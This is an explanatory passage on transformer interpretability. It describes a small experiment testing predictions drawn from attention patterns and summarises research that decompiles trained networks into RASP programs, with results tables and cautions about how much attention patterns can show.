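Attention patterns are more useful when they lead to testable predictions, as in an informal experiment with very small networks. Each training sequence was a random block of six letters, such as ABCDEF, repeated four times. The networks had four heads per layer, no MLPs and between 5,000 and 10,000 parameters. One had two layers. Another had a single layer with smeared keys, which mix each position's key with the previous one so that one layer can do what an induction head does.

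The experimenter looked at both the attention patterns and the weights. To see whether a circuit copies letters or suppresses them, one can compute the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of the matrix that maps input letters to output scores, then calculate

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

A value near 1 means the circuit raises the scores of the letters it receives, and a value near −1 means it lowers them. For the direct path from the embedding to the output, which bypasses attention, the value was close to −1, so both networks lowered the score of the current letter. This usually helps, because the next letter in a random block matches the current one only one time in 26. But it should make the second letter of a pair harder to predict in blocks with doubled letters, such as AABBCC.

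Two heads in the one-layer network also had values fairly close to −1. They attended to the last few letters and suppressed them. They might have seemed to copy those letters if the experimenter had looked only at the attention pattern.

The attention patterns led to another prediction. The two-layer network seemed to copy from the first place where the next letter had appeared, while the one-layer network mostly copied from the most recent one. In ordinary sequences the two methods give the same answer because all the blocks are identical. They should differ after a beginning such as XYZRSTABCDEF, where the first method continues with XYZRST and the second with ABCDEF. These are the losses, with lower values for better predictions:

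| Sequence | One layer with smeared keys | Two layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random test sequences | 1.24 | 1.40 |
| Doubled letters | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| XYZRSTABCDEF, then the first block twice | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| XYZRSTABCDEF, then the second block twice | 0.73 | 6.42 |

If the test loss covers the whole sequence, about 0.7 to 0.8 of it is unavoidable, because the first six letters are unpredictable. Both networks were therefore above the best possible loss by similarly large amounts. Doubled letters raised the loss of both, as expected from the weights. On the last kind of sequence, the networks behaved very differently. The two-layer network's loss of 6.42 was about twice the 3.26 it would get by guessing uniformly among 26 letters, so it was confidently predicting something else.

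This result is also evidence that the two-layer network had not learned an ordinary induction circuit. If the letters in the example are all different, such a circuit correctly predicts at least ten of the last twelve letters, whichever block comes next. The network must have done something else, probably copying from the first block by position. Since the blocks always had six letters, training did not favor matching letters over counting positions.

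The evidence comes from only a few networks, and the experimenter was unsure how the two-layer network worked in detail. The one-layer network's preference for the second block was fairly weak. But the experiment could have proved the predictions wrong, because they were about inputs the networks had rarely or never seen.

### Translating a network into a program

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, try to account for the whole network. Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs that a transformer could follow, and Huang and colleagues go in the opposite direction, from trained weights to a program. Their version of RASP uses the softmax, so it can represent unequal attention weights. The procedure has five steps:

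1. Replace layer normalization with a linear operation, which rescales every vector by the same fixed number.
2. Rewrite the network as a program with a separate variable for each path that information can take. A first-layer attention score, for example, becomes a sum of four terms, because both the query and the key contain a token and a position.
3. Remove as many connections as possible, using trainable masks like those that Mondorf and colleagues put on neurons. Constants, also chosen by training, take the place of what the removed connections carried.
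4. Split each MLP into parts with a single input where possible, and try to replace each part with a simple function, such as one that keeps only the largest entry.
5. Try to replace the remaining matrices with simple rules, such as "attend where the key equals the query". Where no rule fits, a person has to interpret the matrix.

If layer normalization is exactly linear, the second step changes nothing about what the network computes. But the resulting program is far too long to read. It has 56 lines for a network with one layer of four heads, and 16,201,616 for a network with four layers of four heads. Huang and colleagues therefore remove connections in stages, starting with large groups, without ever writing out the full program. Both of these networks had learned to find the most frequent character in a string, and the procedure reduced their programs to the same three lines.

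The program for copying a list without repeated tokens is an induction circuit. The procedure found it without a researcher first picking out promising heads.

The sorting program comes from a network with one layer and one head. Its attention matrix has the highest scores for numbers slightly larger than the current one, so the head outputs a mixture dominated by the successor. The MLP then picks the largest entry in the mixture. Gatmiry and colleagues proposed similar roles for attention and the MLP in their single-stage networks.

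### How well the programs match the networks

Huang and colleagues measure faithfulness by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the original network make the same prediction at every scored position. The program therefore has to reproduce the network's mistakes as well as its correct answers. They count a translation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and they report the shortest program that qualifies. The networks were trained on inputs of up to 50 tokens, but the comparison uses inputs of up to 150.

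Eleven of the tasks were algorithmic, such as copying, sorting and counting. On eight of them, at least one network worked on inputs much longer than those in training, and the procedure could translate these networks. It failed on the networks that did not generalize, including those for copying with repeated tokens, binary addition and deciding whether the number of 1s is even. Some of the results are:

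| Task | Network | Accuracy up to 50 tokens (%) | Accuracy at 101–150 tokens (%) | Translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort | [1] | 97.8 | 100.0 | yes |
| Copy without repeats | [1,1] | 100.0 | 99.1 | yes |
| Copy without repeats | four layers, four heads each | 100.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Count from one number to another | [4] | 100.0 | 0.0 | no |
| Count from one number to another | [4,4] | 100.0 | 99.3 | yes |

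Differences in training data probably explain why this sorting result differs from that of Gatmiry and colleagues, whose networks with one layer and one head failed on longer lists. Huang and colleagues used lists of up to 50 numbers from a range of 150. In a list of 50, a third of the gaps between neighboring numbers in sorted order are 1, compared with only about 6% in Gatmiry and colleagues' lists of 16 numbers from a range of 256. A single head can apparently learn to separate close numbers if the training data contain enough of them.

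The other 17 tasks were formal languages, in which the network has to output every symbol that could come next. The procedure translated nine of the 14 networks that generalized to longer inputs and none of the three that did not.

Failure to find a program is hard to interpret, because the network may have no simple algorithm or may have one that depends on ordinary layer normalization. For brackets of a single type, the procedure translated networks for maximum depths of 2, 4 and 12 but not 3. The network for depth 3 was perfect on long inputs, so a limit of the method seems the more likely reason for that failure. Six other networks were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens but failed on longer ones. When Huang and colleagues compared programs and networks only on the shorter inputs, they could translate three of the six.

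Generalization and translation also do not always occur together across random seeds. The researchers trained ten networks for each of the eight algorithmic tasks. All ten sorting networks generalized and had translations. When the task was to copy strings in which each pair of neighboring tokens is unique, all ten generalized but only seven had translations. When the task was to find the most common bit in each of three interleaved sequences, none of the ten generalized but two had translations.

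### Equal attention in different programs

The program for brackets with a maximum depth of 4 gives a trained example of uniform attention. Because there is only one type of bracket, the network can count instead of matching pairs. It attends equally to everything, which gives it the shares of opening brackets, closing brackets and the start token. The MLP then applies three rules:

- Another bracket can open if the share of opening brackets exceeds that of closing brackets by less than four times the share of the start token.
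- A bracket can close if the share of opening brackets is larger.
- The sequence can end if the two shares are equal.

After two opening brackets and one closing bracket, for example, the shares are 1/2 for opening brackets, 1/4 for closing brackets and 1/4 for the start token. The difference between the two bracket shares is 1/4, which is less than four times the start token's share, so another bracket can open. The start token appears only once, so its share indicates how long the sequence is.

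The program for finding the most frequent character also starts with each token's share, but the largest share determines its answer. The two networks' attention could therefore look the same even though they solve different problems. Attention can also differ between networks that use similar methods. For depths of 2 and 12, the networks gave opening and closing brackets different weights but still used more complicated versions of the same counting method.

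### Evidence beyond the attention pattern

Suppose a second-layer head trained on repeated six-letter blocks always attends to the letter that should come next. An induction circuit would produce this pattern, but so would a head that looks a fixed distance back. To distinguish them, a researcher could change the block length, which changes the distance to that letter. If the head still attends to the letter that should come next, the researcher can test whether it relies on previous-letter information from the first layer. If it does, replacing that information with information from another sequence should make the head attend elsewhere. The researcher also has to check that the OV circuit raises the score of the attended letter and that redirecting the head's attention changes the prediction.

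Researchers who intervene this way must decide whether to let the rest of the network adapt. Wen and colleagues contrast two earlier studies of language models. In one, researchers disabled one head and left the others unchanged, and the most important heads usually did not have recognizable patterns. In the other, researchers removed heads gradually while continuing to train the network, and most of the surviving heads had recognizable functions. The second method shows what a smaller network can do after retraining, so its results may not describe the original heads. Huang and colleagues keep most of the original weights fixed while they remove connections, but they train the replacement constants and sometimes refit the MLPs.

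A program can match a network on random inputs and still misdescribe it. For example, a program that always outputs the successor would pass a random-input test for the single-stage sorting networks, even though those networks make errors on consecutive numbers. Testing on longer inputs, as Huang and colleagues do, makes such mismatches easier to find. A stricter test would use inputs on which the proposed program and its closest alternatives give different outputs. The program also has to be understandable. In the published programs, ready-made rules could replace only 34% of the attention-score operations and 19% of the MLP operations, so people still had to do much of the interpretation by inspecting matrices and examples.

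A claim about how a design solves a task needs evidence from more than one trained network. All ten of Huang and colleagues' sorting networks had the same connections after pruning, but Wen and colleagues' bracket networks reached similar accuracy with quite different attention patterns. An attention pattern from a single seed doesn't show whether other seeds would produce a similar one.
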